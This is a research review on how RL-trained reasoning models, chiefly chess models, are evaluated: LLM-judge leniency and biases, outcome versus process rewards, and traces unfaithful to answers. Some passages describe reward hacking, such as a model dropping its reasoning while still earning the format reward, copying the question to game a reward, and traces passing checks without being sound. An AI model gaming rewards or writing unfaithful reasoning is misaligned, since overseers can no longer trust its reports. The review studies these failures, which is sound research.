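Tu and colleagues conclude that traces mislead weak judges, while strong judges can use them as evidence. The first claim is clearly right, but the second is less certain because the strong judges also rejected more right answers when they saw the traces. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of correct verdicts rose from 76% to 84%, but only because most of the answers it judged were wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the same error rates would lower its share from 81% to 74%, while DeepSeek-V3.1's would rise slightly, from 73% to 76%. Seeing the traces seems to have increased these judges' strictness much more than their ability to tell right answers from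 wrong ones.

Even the strong judges accepted more wrong answers when the traces came from DeepSeek-V3.1 than when they came from a small Qwen model. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's traces look convincing even when they are wrong.

They also tested what the judges respond to by adding four true but irrelevant sentences, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, to the start of each trace. The answers stayed the same, and 45% of them were right. Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91% to 61%, GPT-4o's from 49% to 18%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24% to 1%. When the added sentences were false, Qwen3-8B accepted fewer answers than with true ones (48%), but GPT-4o accepted slightly more (23%). Most of the drop therefore came from interrupting the argument, whether or not the added sentences were true. Acceptance fell less when the same sentences came at the end of a trace.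 A judge might therefore score an early checkpoint's trace lower than a late checkpoint's because it opens with a clumsy remark, even if the arguments are otherwise equally good.

### Leniency can look like progress

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, separated a judge's leniency from its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave 14 models a question about an image and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation. Let $R_w$ be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and $R_r$ the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

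$$d'=z(R_w)-z(R_r),\qquad c=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(R_w)+z(R_r)\right]$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that the judge discriminates better, and a lower $c$ means that it accepts answers more readily.

Adding a plain explanation lowered the average $R_w$ from 42.4% to 29.7%, and $R_r$ from 23.3% to 12.6%. Calculated from these averages, $c$ falls from −0.46 to −0.84, while $d'$ changes little, from 0.54 to 0.61. The judges became more lenient towards both right and wrong answers. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so accuracy alone barely reveals the change.

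Explanations written to be persuasive, using 41 different techniques, swayed judges no more than plain ones. Generic text that didn't support the specific answer made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. Judges were swayed by an argument for the particular answer, which is what a rationale provides.

Knowing the right answer only partly protected judges from persuasive explanations. On a set of easy questions, the judges answered 93% correctly themselves, but persuasive explanations still reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna did not become more lenient on the main test, though Luna did on a second set of images.

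This leniency is a serious problem for comparing checkpoints. If the late checkpoint argues more smoothly, a judge may approve more of its traces even though the share of sound ones hasn't changed. Cai and colleagues recommend reporting verdicts on right and wrong answers separately, which would expose the problem. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, also helped on average. But the conservative instruction raised one model's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by 1 point, so researchers need to test it on the judge they plan to use.

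### Length and the judge's own style

Other biases may also favour late checkpoints. Research summarised in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) finds that LLM judges tend to prefer long responses, an authoritative tone and fluent prose. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores a faulty step because the final result is correct. It also cites evidence that fake references and rich formatting sway people as well as models.

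Length bias matters here because RL often makes traces longer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges were more robust to every bias it tested when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Length was the most disruptive bias for the judge that didn't reason first, reducing its average consistency to about 74%.

Model judges may also favour writing that resembles their own. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that judges prefer models from their own family. In experiments by Tu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B accepted 61% of its own answers when they were identified as its own and 62% when it judged them as an outsider. This suggests that identifying the author makes little difference, but the style was the same in both cases, so the comparison can't rule out a preference for that style.

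There is a hint of such a preference in the chess comments. Kim, Goh and colleagues also built a GPT-based judge that received engine output. It gave the forum users' comments 0.51 for relevance, close to the 0.52 the players gave them, but it gave GPT-4o's comments 0.79, well above the players' 0.49. The judge may have favored its own style or longer comments, since GPT-4o's averaged 27 words and the forum users' 16. Either way, its scores would have greatly exaggerated the difference between the two sets of comments.

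### Finding the broken step

Judging whether reasoning is sound requires finding the step that fails. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 mathematics solutions in which human annotators had approved every step, and replaced one step in each with a plausible but illogical version. The three models they tested as judges, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, reported errors in 88–94% of the altered solutions. But they also reported errors in 40–55% of the original solutions, and the best of them, o4-mini, located the altered step only 68% of the time.

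If one trace in five contained an error, about 63% of the traces that o4-mini flagged would be false alarms.

The judges also failed to notice missing reasoning. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution, the judges still gave an average completeness score of around 3 out of 4. It's hard to say how inaccurate these scores were, because some of the deleted steps may have been unnecessary and GPT-4.1 was both a judge and the source of the reference scores. Still, scores from a judge that barely penalizes such large gaps can't establish that a late checkpoint explains its reasoning more fully than an early one.

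### A judge with a chess engine

In chess, researchers can give the judge some facts to work with. Bhaskar and colleagues did this when they evaluated QUEEN, the chess model introduced in the first section. Its training explains why the prose needed separate grading:

1. They connected a chess network with 240 million parameters, which reads the board, to a general language model with about 3 billion, which writes the text.
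2. They trained the connection on questions with answers that a program had generated, such as which piece stands on a square or which captures are possible, including after up to eight further moves.
3. They had the model imitate explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, keeping 8,602 of 15,000 after removing those that recommended illegal moves or mistakes.
4. In each of seven further rounds, the model explained a position, proposed three moves and explained the positions they led to. Another language model merged these explanations into one for the original position, with instructions to add nothing new. If the merged explanation improved on the model's original line of play, it became training data.

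Stockfish checked the moves throughout, but nothing checked whether the prose was true. A merged explanation could call a move a fork (an attack on two pieces at once) when it wasn't one and still pass if the moves were good.

GPT-5.6 Sol graded each explanation from 1 to 5 on three separate scales: structural hallucinations, conceptual hallucinations, and fluency. Structural hallucinations are illegal or bad moves in the lines the explanation discusses. Conceptual hallucinations are false claims about patterns and themes, such as the imaginary fork. The judge was prompted to ignore conceptual errors when grading structure, and vice versa.

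The judge also received Stockfish's three best moves, with their evaluations and continuations, and how much each move in the explanation's main line reduced the chance of winning. The table shows the judge's grades, where higher is better, next to the share of main lines without a mistake on 1,000 ordinary positions, which can be measured without a judge.

| | Lines without a mistake | Structure | Concepts | Fluency |
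|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 66.6% | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.0% | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.5% | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47.1% | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1-4B | not measured | 2.48 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

The grades for structure follow the engine's measure fairly well, with three models close together and Luna well behind. This agreement is partly due to the judge having seen the check of each line. Sol and C1-4B received nearly the same grades for fluency, even though C1-4B's first move was a mistake or illegal on 61% of the same positions. A single overall grade would have hidden this contrast between structure and fluency.

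The engine output helps least with concepts, where Sol's high grade for its own explanations is most open to doubt. The evaluation had no human ratings to check the grades against. Bhaskar and colleagues also did not run the judge without engine output, so it is unknown how much that output improved the grades.

When Kim, Goh and colleagues gave GPT-4o engine output to help it write chess comments, the share that mentioned illegal moves or missing pieces fell from 46% to 28%, but misjudgements of long-term advantages barely changed, from 28% to 26%. This is the best available hint of how the same information would affect a judge, which would probably improve in a similarly uneven way.

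The paper describes the structure scale as covering whether an explanation considers reasonable alternatives, but the prompt mainly penalises bad and illegal moves, so an explanation that discusses fewer moves has fewer chances to lose points. QUEEN's explanations covered 30 moves on average, counting each side's moves separately, and Sol's covered about 24, so the scale may have penalised QUEEN for being thorough.

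### Dividing the work

One of QUEEN's printed explanations contains two errors that a chess engine's evaluations wouldn't reveal. It describes a Black knight on f8 as "still on its starting square", although Black's knights start on b8 and g8. It also says that a bishop moving to d6 gains time against White's rook, but the rook is on f2, which the bishop can't attack from d6. A short program could catch both errors once a language model had extracted the claims, as in the hallucination counts by Dionisopoulos and colleagues. Researchers should still check a sample of the extractions by hand.

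For chess traces, a sensible division would be:

| Claim | Who should check it |
|---|---|
| A piece is on a square, a move is legal, a piece is pinned or unprotected | A program that knows the rules |
| A move is best, or a reply refutes it | An engine |
| The prose matches the engine's lines, or the trace overlooks a critical reply | An LLM judge with engine output |
| A plan suits the position, or an argument really supports the move | A strong player, with an engine at hand |

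Before relying on the judge for the third row, researchers should test it on traces with planted errors and on traces known to be sound, since false alarms matter as much as missed errors. The judge should preferably come from a different model family than the checkpoints.

Another option is to measure whether an explanation helps its reader play. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) gave language models descriptions of a strategy and had them play out 100 puzzles. At each of the opponent's turns, Cui and colleagues tried three strong replies and continued with the one that the player handled worst. They scored the final position with Stockfish and compared the result with play without a description.

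Descriptions based on an engine's strategy helped, while those based only on general concepts, such as king safety, usually added little. This test is hard to pass with style alone, but a description that gives the right moves with false reasons can still pass, so the test measures usefulness more than soundness. Cui and colleagues also warn against relying on language models in place of human players.

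Expert reading is slow. The five players needed about four hours each to grade their 250 comments, most of them under 30 words, and a full trace takes much longer than a comment. Without an engine, players at their level also can't reliably judge the plans of a model as strong as QUEEN.

But experts can notice failures that nobody has thought to measure. For example, the late ChessArena trace about the free bishop contains a faulty check for a protecting pawn. A program would confirm that there is no pawn on g5 and that the bishop is unprotected, and an engine would rate the capture as good, but a chess player would see that the absence of a pawn on g5 doesn't establish that the bishop is unprotected. Once a reader has noticed such an error, researchers can write a rule to detect it and count how often it occurs at each checkpoint.

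## If only the answer is rewarded, does the reasoning improve as well?

Rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning, but only to the extent that sound reasoning makes a right answer more likely. Most RL for reasoning uses an outcome reward, which depends on the final answer alone. A process reward also scores the steps. Under an outcome reward, training reinforces everything in a rollout that reaches the right answer, including any false steps, so the effect on the reasoning depends on which kinds of trace reach the right answer most often.

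### One hundred rollouts of the rook position

Say a model writes 100 rollouts for the rook position from the first section and earns 1 for the checkmate `e1e8` and 0 for anything else. Some traces are sound, some rely on the imaginary pin that keeps Black's rook from defending, and the rest are flawed in other ways. The numbers are invented:

| Kind of trace | Rollouts | Ending in `e1e8` | Average advantage |
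|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20 | 18 | +0.8 |
| Imaginary pin | 20 | 20 | +1.0 |
| Other flaws | 60 | 12 | −0.6 |

Half of the rollouts are right, so each right one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The 80 flawed traces have an average advantage of −0.2, so on the whole training favours sound reasoning. But traces that rely on the imaginary pin are reinforced more strongly on average than sound traces, because they reach the checkmate every time.

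Training on other positions may correct this habit. If Black's rook stood on a8, it could capture the white rook on e8, and a model that treated the black rook as pinned would lose its own rook for nothing. With enough positions like that in the training data, the habit would reduce the model's reward.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned the optimistic half of this argument into a theorem. Let $p$ be the share of traces that are sound, $\alpha$ the chance that a sound trace ends in the right answer, $\beta$ the same chance for a flawed trace, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantages are

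$$\bar{A}_{\text{sound}}=\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad \bar{A}_{\text{flawed}}=-\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

In the example, $p=0.2$, $\alpha=0.9$, $\beta=0.4$ and $\sigma=0.5$, which gives an expected advantage of +0.8 for sound traces and −0.2 for unsound ones. Whenever $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, GRPO favours sound traces on average. Wen and colleagues accept that this condition can fail, since a model may have biases from pretraining that produce right answers for wrong reasons.

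The theorem has three limitations. It averages over all flawed traces, so a particular flaw, such as the imaginary pin, can still spread. It also isn't specific to soundness. Wen and colleagues use the same argument, with "long" in place of "sound", to explain why responses grow during RL, and it would work equally well for any phrase or habit that tends to accompany right answers. Finally, the push toward sound reasoning disappears as $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$, which happens when a model can find the answer without its trace.

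*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model stopped writing any reasoning partway through RL but still received the reward for using the right format. Models first trained on example traces kept writing coherent traces under the same RL method, but the traces tended to get shorter under Dr. GRPO.

### What many tries reveal about the original model

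In mathematics, researchers disagree about whether RL teaches new reasoning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models before and after RL using pass@k with large values of $k$. They reasoned that a problem is within a model's reach if the model solves it in even one of many tries. They tested the models on mathematics, programming and questions about images, with the same prompt and temperature for both models in each pair.

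The RL models did better on a single try, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead of its RL version at 128 tries. In one of the researchers' own RL runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach, but also makes it lose some others. By contrast, a model trained with SFT on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, stayed well above its base model at every $k$ they tested.

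Lucky guesses are a problem with this measure. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would be right at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the traces for the hardest problems each model had solved (those with a success rate below 5%). On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case. This is decent evidence that the base models weren't just guessing, although the AIME sample is tiny. The results were similar in programming, where guessing is much less of a concern because a solution has to pass a set of tests.

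Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the RL models' reasoning paths were all present in the base models. Part of their evidence is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}=\left(\frac{1}{p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T}\right)^{1/T}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the $t$-th token after reading the problem and the earlier tokens. The base model gave the RL model's responses low perplexity, similar to that of its own most typical responses. But this test used only two problems, and averaging over tokens can hide a rare step. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a single crucial token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 makes the response a thousand times less likely but raises the perplexity by only 0.7%.

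### Counting an answer only if its trace is sound

Wen and colleagues replied that pass@k gives base models too much credit. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if its answer is right and its trace (or chain of thought, hence "CoT") is also correct and complete. If $D$ of $G$ responses to a problem meet both conditions, then

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K=1-\binom{G-D}{K}\bigg/\binom{G}{K}$$

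The fraction is the chance that $K$ responses drawn from the $G$ include none of the $D$ good ones. An 8-billion-parameter LLM judge checked each trace several times, and the researchers read some of the hardest cases themselves.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the RL model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 tries. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The difference was much less clear on two easier sets, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to its physics problems and free-form answers, which differ from the integer-answer mathematics problems used in training.

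The new measure depends heavily on the judge, especially at large $K$, where one accepted trace is enough for a problem to count as solved. If a base model reaches the right answer ten times by luck and the judge wrongly accepts one flawed trace in ten, there is a 65% chance that the problem counts as solved. This kind of error helps the base model, so it can't explain the RL model's lead, but wrongly rejecting the base model's sound traces could. The judge has to reject incomplete traces, and base models often write tersely, so it may reject some of their sound but abbreviated solutions. If a base model had only two sound traces for a problem and the judge rejected half of such traces, there would be a 25% chance that the problem didn't count as solved.

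Even a perfect judge couldn't show that a sound solution was absent from the base model. A solution with a probability of 1 in 5,000 would be missing from 1,024 tries about 81% of the time. RL could make such a solution common, much as it raised the probability of some very unlikely correct moves in the chess models of Shen and colleagues.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training and judged traces during it. Among responses with right answers, the share with sound traces rose from the first steps. But on the easier training questions, the model soon answered almost everything correctly while a substantial share of its traces still had flaws. Flawed traces on those questions must therefore have ended in right answers nearly as often as sound ones. The paper predicts that $\beta$, the rate at which flawed traces reach right answers, will fall during training. Here it seems to have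 approached 1, so the outcome reward barely favored sound traces.

Other results are mixed. Wen and colleagues cite a 2025 study, AceReason-Nemotron, that found statistically significant gains in ordinary pass@K up to 1,024 tries. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can take a model beyond its base model if the training follows a curriculum. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) generally reduced errors in derivations, copying and arithmetic more than SFT on reasoning chains did, as judged by o4-mini. However, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL changes a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

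These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. RL can make a model produce sound traces more often by making it more likely to write traces it could already produce. The AIME results and the drop in errors are fairly good evidence that this happens, and the fall in false claims about the board in the chess models of Dionisopoulos and colleagues is consistent with this. Whether RL also creates solutions that the base model could never have written is still open, and no finite number of samples can fully settle it.

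### Traces from the wrong maze

Both sides of that dispute assume that a sound trace helps a model reach its answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models on traces that had nothing to do with the problem.

The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of the A\* algorithm's search, and a correct path. A\* keeps a list of squares to explore and always continues from the one with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance to the goal. The record includes each square that A\* adds to its list or finishes with. A program can therefore replay a model's trace and find any step that breaks the rules, such as entering a wall or finishing with a square that was never on the list.

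The models had about 380 million parameters and learned from scratch, with 500,000 examples each. Some trained on the correct traces. For others, the researchers shuffled the traces among the mazes, so that each maze came with its own correct path but a search of a different maze. They then trained both kinds with GRPO, rewarding correct solutions. These are the results on mazes of the same type as in training:

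| Training mazes and traces | Correct paths, before → after GRPO | Valid traces among these, before → after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| No loops, correct traces | 80% → 90% | 97% → 98% |
| No loops, swapped traces | 83% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 56% → 89% | 81% → 43% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

The models trained on swapped traces wrote out a search of a different maze and then usually gave a correct path through the one in the prompt. The traces still seemed to help, since a model trained on loop-free mazes without traces found only 10% of the paths.

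The third row matters most for an outcome reward. Valid traces became much rarer among the correct solutions. The model had started solving harder mazes with messier searches, but that can't fully explain the drop, because the share of all mazes with both a correct path and a valid trace also fell, from about 46% to 39%. The most common error after GRPO was finishing with a square that wasn't on the list. One such error invalidates a whole trace, so many of the invalid traces may still have described most of a real search.

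A smaller experiment mixed the two kinds of trace in the training data, again with loop-free mazes:

| Share of traces swapped | Correct paths, before → after GRPO | Valid traces among these, before → after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 65% → 83% | 85% → 92% |
| Half | 62% → 88% | 81% → 74% |
| Three quarters | 60% → 91% | 30% → 13% |

With the same reward, RL made valid traces more common in one model and less common in the other two. We would expect this if RL favours whichever kind of trace more often precedes a correct path in that model. This explanation is a guess, because Valmeekam and colleagues don't report success rates for each kind of trace, but it fits the condition in Wen and colleagues' theorem well.

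The experiment shows that a correct answer doesn't guarantee a correct trace, even when the trace is perfectly formatted and the model needed training on traces to perform well. One possible explanation, proposed in *State over Tokens* (2025), is that reasoning tokens carry the state of a computation from one step to the next without necessarily meaning what they appear to mean in English. A chess model could, in principle, write an analysis of the wrong position and still use it to find the right move.

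It's much less clear that large language models behave like this. The small models had never seen ordinary language, so they had to learn what every symbol meant from the mazes and traces alone. A pretrained model already associates words such as "wall" and "distance" with many other things, which may make it harder to train the model to ignore the content of its trace. Large models also write free prose about many subjects, and those traces rarely have to follow one particular algorithm.

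The paper's test of a pretrained model supports this doubt. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 loop-free mazes with the traces written in English. They describe the results as largely consistent with the others, because the model trained on swapped traces found 98% of paths, compared with 1.3% for the model without fine-tuning. But a model trained on paths alone found 99.7%, so the swapped traces didn't help. On a different type of maze, with long corridors, the scores were 99% with correct traces, 78% with none and 77% with swapped ones. Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five types of maze. The researchers didn't report results for GRPO on this model, so it is unknown whether its traces would also have lost their validity.

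### Rewarding claims about the board

If an outcome reward doesn't reliably produce sound traces, developers can reward the traces too. Kim and colleagues, whose chess models became less consistent under an outcome reward, tried this with what they call verifiable process supervision.

Besides a likely continuation and a chance of winning, their fixed format states whether each candidate move captures something or gives check, and who is ahead by how many pawns. During RL, a program compares these claims with the rules or with Stockfish's analysis. The total reward is

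$$R=R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{move}}+\sum_k w_k r_k$$

where $R_{\text{move}}$ is a chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after the chosen move, and each $r_k$ is a score from 0 to 1 for one kind of claim:

- A claim about a capture earns 1 only if it also names the right piece and square.
- A claimed chance of winning earns full marks if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the engine's figure, and the score falls steadily to zero at 10 points. An estimate that is 5 points off earns about half.
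- A predicted continuation earns more for matching the engine's early moves than its later ones.
- The trace also earns a reward if the chosen move is the one with the highest claimed chance of winning.

A missing claim receives no reward. The weights $w_k$ add up to 1 and shift during training towards the claims the model still gets wrong. The models soon learned to recognise checks, so the weight for checks fell from one seventh to its minimum of 5% within 20 steps, while the weight for continuations rose to 24%.

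The table compares RL with the outcome reward alone and RL with the added process reward, both starting from the same SFT checkpoints:

| | Qwen3-8B, outcome only | Qwen3-8B, with process reward | Llama-8B, outcome only | Llama-8B, with process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the best move | 53.4% | 53.6% | 54.1% | 54.5% |
| Describes captures correctly | 21.5% | 61.5% | 12.0% | 52.3% |
| Average error in the claimed chance, in points | 45 | 22 | 73 | 29 |
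| Overlap with the engine's line | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Chosen move has the highest claimed chance | 72.1% | 97.8% | 31.2% | 98.5% |

(Llama-8B here is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.)

The process reward made the claims far more accurate, but the moves hardly improved. The differences in the first row could easily be due to chance. If accurate claims led these models to good moves, such a large gain in accuracy should have improved the moves more. The models may instead choose moves mostly by recognising patterns.

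The results for the outcome reward look worse than they are, because Kim and colleagues count a missing estimate as an error of 100 points. In Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, outcome-only RL led to an average error of 100 points and a consistency of zero, which makes sense only if the model had practically stopped giving estimates. It still predicted continuations about as well as before. The Llama model's error of 73 points would result if it left out about 59% of its estimates and was otherwise as accurate as before RL. So the outcome reward may have led the models to omit estimates more than to give wrong ones, which would mislead readers less. Some of the apparent contradictions may also come from traces without estimates.

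### Judging with accuracy held equal

A judge that sees engine analysis may prefer a trace simply because it recommends a better move. To rule this out, Kim and colleagues chose checkpoints with nearly the same accuracy. They compared models trained with the process reward against models trained by outcome-only RL without the SFT stage, which write free-form traces. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash graded the traces from 1 to 5, and these are the averages for Qwen3-8B:

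| | Outcome only | With process reward |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the best move | 50.7% | 50.5% |
| Relevance | 2.50 | 2.86 |
| Completeness | 2.30 | 3.24 |
| Clarity | 2.43 | 3.75 |
| Fluency | 3.10 | 3.83 |

The Llama model showed the same pattern, and all three judges ranked the process-reward models higher overall. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't imply equally good traces. But the grades are weak evidence of whether the claims were true. The judges were told not to assess the accuracy of the numbers when grading relevance and completeness. When grading clarity, they were told to favour concrete evidence such as evaluations and win rates, which the fixed format always supplies. Much of the gap could come from the format the models learned in SFT. A fairer comparison would also have included models with SFT and outcome-only RL, at the same accuracy.

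One annotator graded 50 traces, and the grades agreed well with Claude Opus 4.6's (rank correlations between 0.69 and 0.89). This supports using Claude as the judge on the four scales, but the scales still don't measure whether the reasoning is sound.

### Better evidence, or better at passing the checks?

A process reward can make a trace better at passing the checks without making it better evidence. When Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini instead of the program to assign the process reward, the model drifted towards informal thinking out loud, which GPT-4o-mini may have wrongly graded as careful reasoning. GPT-4o gave the resulting traces an overall grade of 2.25, compared with 2.71 for traces from outcome-only RL, so training on one model's grades seems to have lowered the grades that another model gave.

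Rewarding individual steps has its own side effects. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), small models trained only on process rewards reached 64% accuracy in mathematics, up from 33%, but their traces strayed furthest from the expected number of steps, mostly by being too long. A mixture of nine parts process reward to one part outcome reward produced the most logically valid traces, but 40% of its traces were still invalid on a sample of 45 questions. *TRACE* rewarded the structure of the argument and raised accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.7%, although a well-structured argument can still have false premises.

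Checks by a program are harder to satisfy with style, and they can improve more than they measure. Kim and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with a model of 0.6 billion parameters:

| Training | Right answers | Correct arithmetic steps | Answer matches the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| RL, outcome reward only | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| RL, rewarding arithmetic steps | 75.3% | 90.6% | 81.7% |
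| RL, rewarding a matching answer | 75.2% | 86.3% | 86.5% |
| RL, rewarding both | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

Each process reward helped most with what it checked. But rewarding answers that matched the working also raised the share of correct arithmetic steps by 20 percentage points compared with the outcome reward alone, even though it didn't check arithmetic. Perhaps the model worked more carefully because its answer had to follow from its working. It might also have written easier steps, which could raise the share of correct steps without any improvement in its arithmetic.

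The researchers also edited the chess models' traces to change which candidate move had the highest stated chance of winning. The Qwen model with the process reward then changed its move in 94% of positions, compared with 42% for the outcome-only version, so its final move depends much more on the text. This is partly because the reward trained it to play the move with the highest figure. The model may still select a move first and then write the highest figure next to it. In that case, editing the figures would change the final move even though they weren't the reason the model originally preferred it.

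An evaluation is more informative if the reward didn't include it. Yu and colleagues rewarded traces from which a second model could work out the answer without seeing the question. A model could exploit this reward by copying the question into its trace, so they also evaluated the traces after removing any paraphrase of the question. The scores still improved, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. A comparable test for the chess models would check whether the process reward also improved the accuracy of claims that earned no reward in training, such as whether a piece is pinned or unprotected.

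## What evidence would show that a model's understanding improved?

Suppose that RL rewards a chess model for describing captures correctly, and the model also gets better at recognising pins, which earned it nothing. It would be natural to say that its understanding of chess had improved. That could mean at least three things:

| Meaning of "understanding" | What would count against it |
|---|---|
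| The model performs reliably on new cases | It plays much worse on positions that are unlike its training data but no harder |
| The model knows the state of the board | It misplaces pieces, or breaks rules that matter in the position |
| An internal model of the game drives its choices | Researchers disrupt the supposed internal model and the choices stay the same |

Tracking the position, choosing good moves and working out future moves are different abilities, and a program can have some without the others. A program that picks legal moves at random keeps an exact record of where every piece stands but plays terribly. A strong network might find good moves in new positions by recognising patterns, without working out any future moves. So anyone who claims that a late checkpoint understands more than an early one should say which of these abilities they mean.

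### Evidence from decisions, behaviour and internals

Ciancarini and Pareschi separate evidence about decisions, such as a strong move, from evidence about the process behind them. Evidence about the process can be behavioural or internal. Behavioural evidence includes a model listing candidate moves, following them up and revising its verdict. Internal evidence comes from inspecting or changing the model's computation.

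Most chess research provides the first kind of evidence. Of the 84 groups of studies in Ciancarini and Pareschi's mapping, 63 examined the choice of a move, 24 calculation or search, and 17 longer-term planning. Only five evaluated whether explanations were faithful. Ciancarini and Pareschi didn't have a second person code all the studies independently, so the exact counts depend on their judgement, but the gap between 63 and 17 is too large for that to matter much.

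A written trace doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. It is observable behaviour, but it can also be part of the computation because the model's earlier tokens are input for later ones. Changing the text can show whether it affects the move, but can't reveal information the model has about the board and never writes down.

### Does RL fail when basic knowledge is missing?

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that RL can't teach a language model to play chess well if the model lacks basic knowledge of the game. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles, with eight rollouts per position. The prompt gave the board as a FEN string and listed the legal moves.

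They compared two rewards. The sparse reward was 1 for the puzzle's solution and 0 for any other move. The dense reward was the chance of winning after the chosen move, as estimated by a chess network with 270 million parameters, so a decent move earned more than a blunder. Both versions added 0.1 for the right format and 0.1 for writing in English.

On 10,000 new puzzles, where the model had to find every move of the solution, the dense reward generally worked better than the sparse reward. The sparse reward failed completely for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama, presumably because these models found the solution too rarely to learn from it. The dense reward also worked better than SFT that trained the model on the best moves without reasoning. But every model's accuracy levelled off at about 25–30% or lower, far below the 60–80% that Hwang and colleagues give for human experts.

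They then tested whether the models lacked good examples of reasoning. They fine-tuned the two larger models on about 1,000 traces from OpenAI's o3 and repeated the RL with the dense reward. The models' own traces became much more thorough, but Qwen's accuracy levelled off at a similar point to where it had without the o3 traces, and Llama's was lower.

One of the resulting Qwen traces has a material count, candidate moves, a detailed comparison and a justification. According to the trace, White's queen can legally move from h5 to g2 because the path is clear, but a queen can't move between those squares. The trace also does not account for White's knight. Here SFT seems to have taught the model the form of a good analysis without the knowledge of the board that it requires.

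To test for that knowledge directly, Hwang and colleagues gave two tasks to the original models and to their instruct versions, which have had extra training to follow instructions. In the first task, the model received a position and one to five moves, and had to write the FEN string of the new position. In the second, it had to pick the better of two moves:

| | New position, both versions | Better move, base version | Better move, instruct version |
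|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 35.8% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 42.7% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 12.7% | 52.4% |

Guessing between two moves would give 50%, so the instruct versions were barely better than chance. The base versions probably fell below chance because they often failed to give a usable answer.

These results support the claim that the models knew little chess, but are weaker evidence that this caused the plateau. All six models scored zero on the first task, so that task can't show whether models with more knowledge gain more from RL. A FEN string also has to be right in every character, so a model that misplaced one pawn would score the same as one that wrote nonsense. Hwang and colleagues report these tests only for models without chess training, so we don't know whether RL improved their knowledge of the board.

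The base models were also limited by something other than chess knowledge. Hwang and colleagues say that the base and instruct versions have the same underlying knowledge, yet the instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B did consistently better during RL. Training was also short, at 150 steps and one pass through the data, so a longer run might have produced better results.

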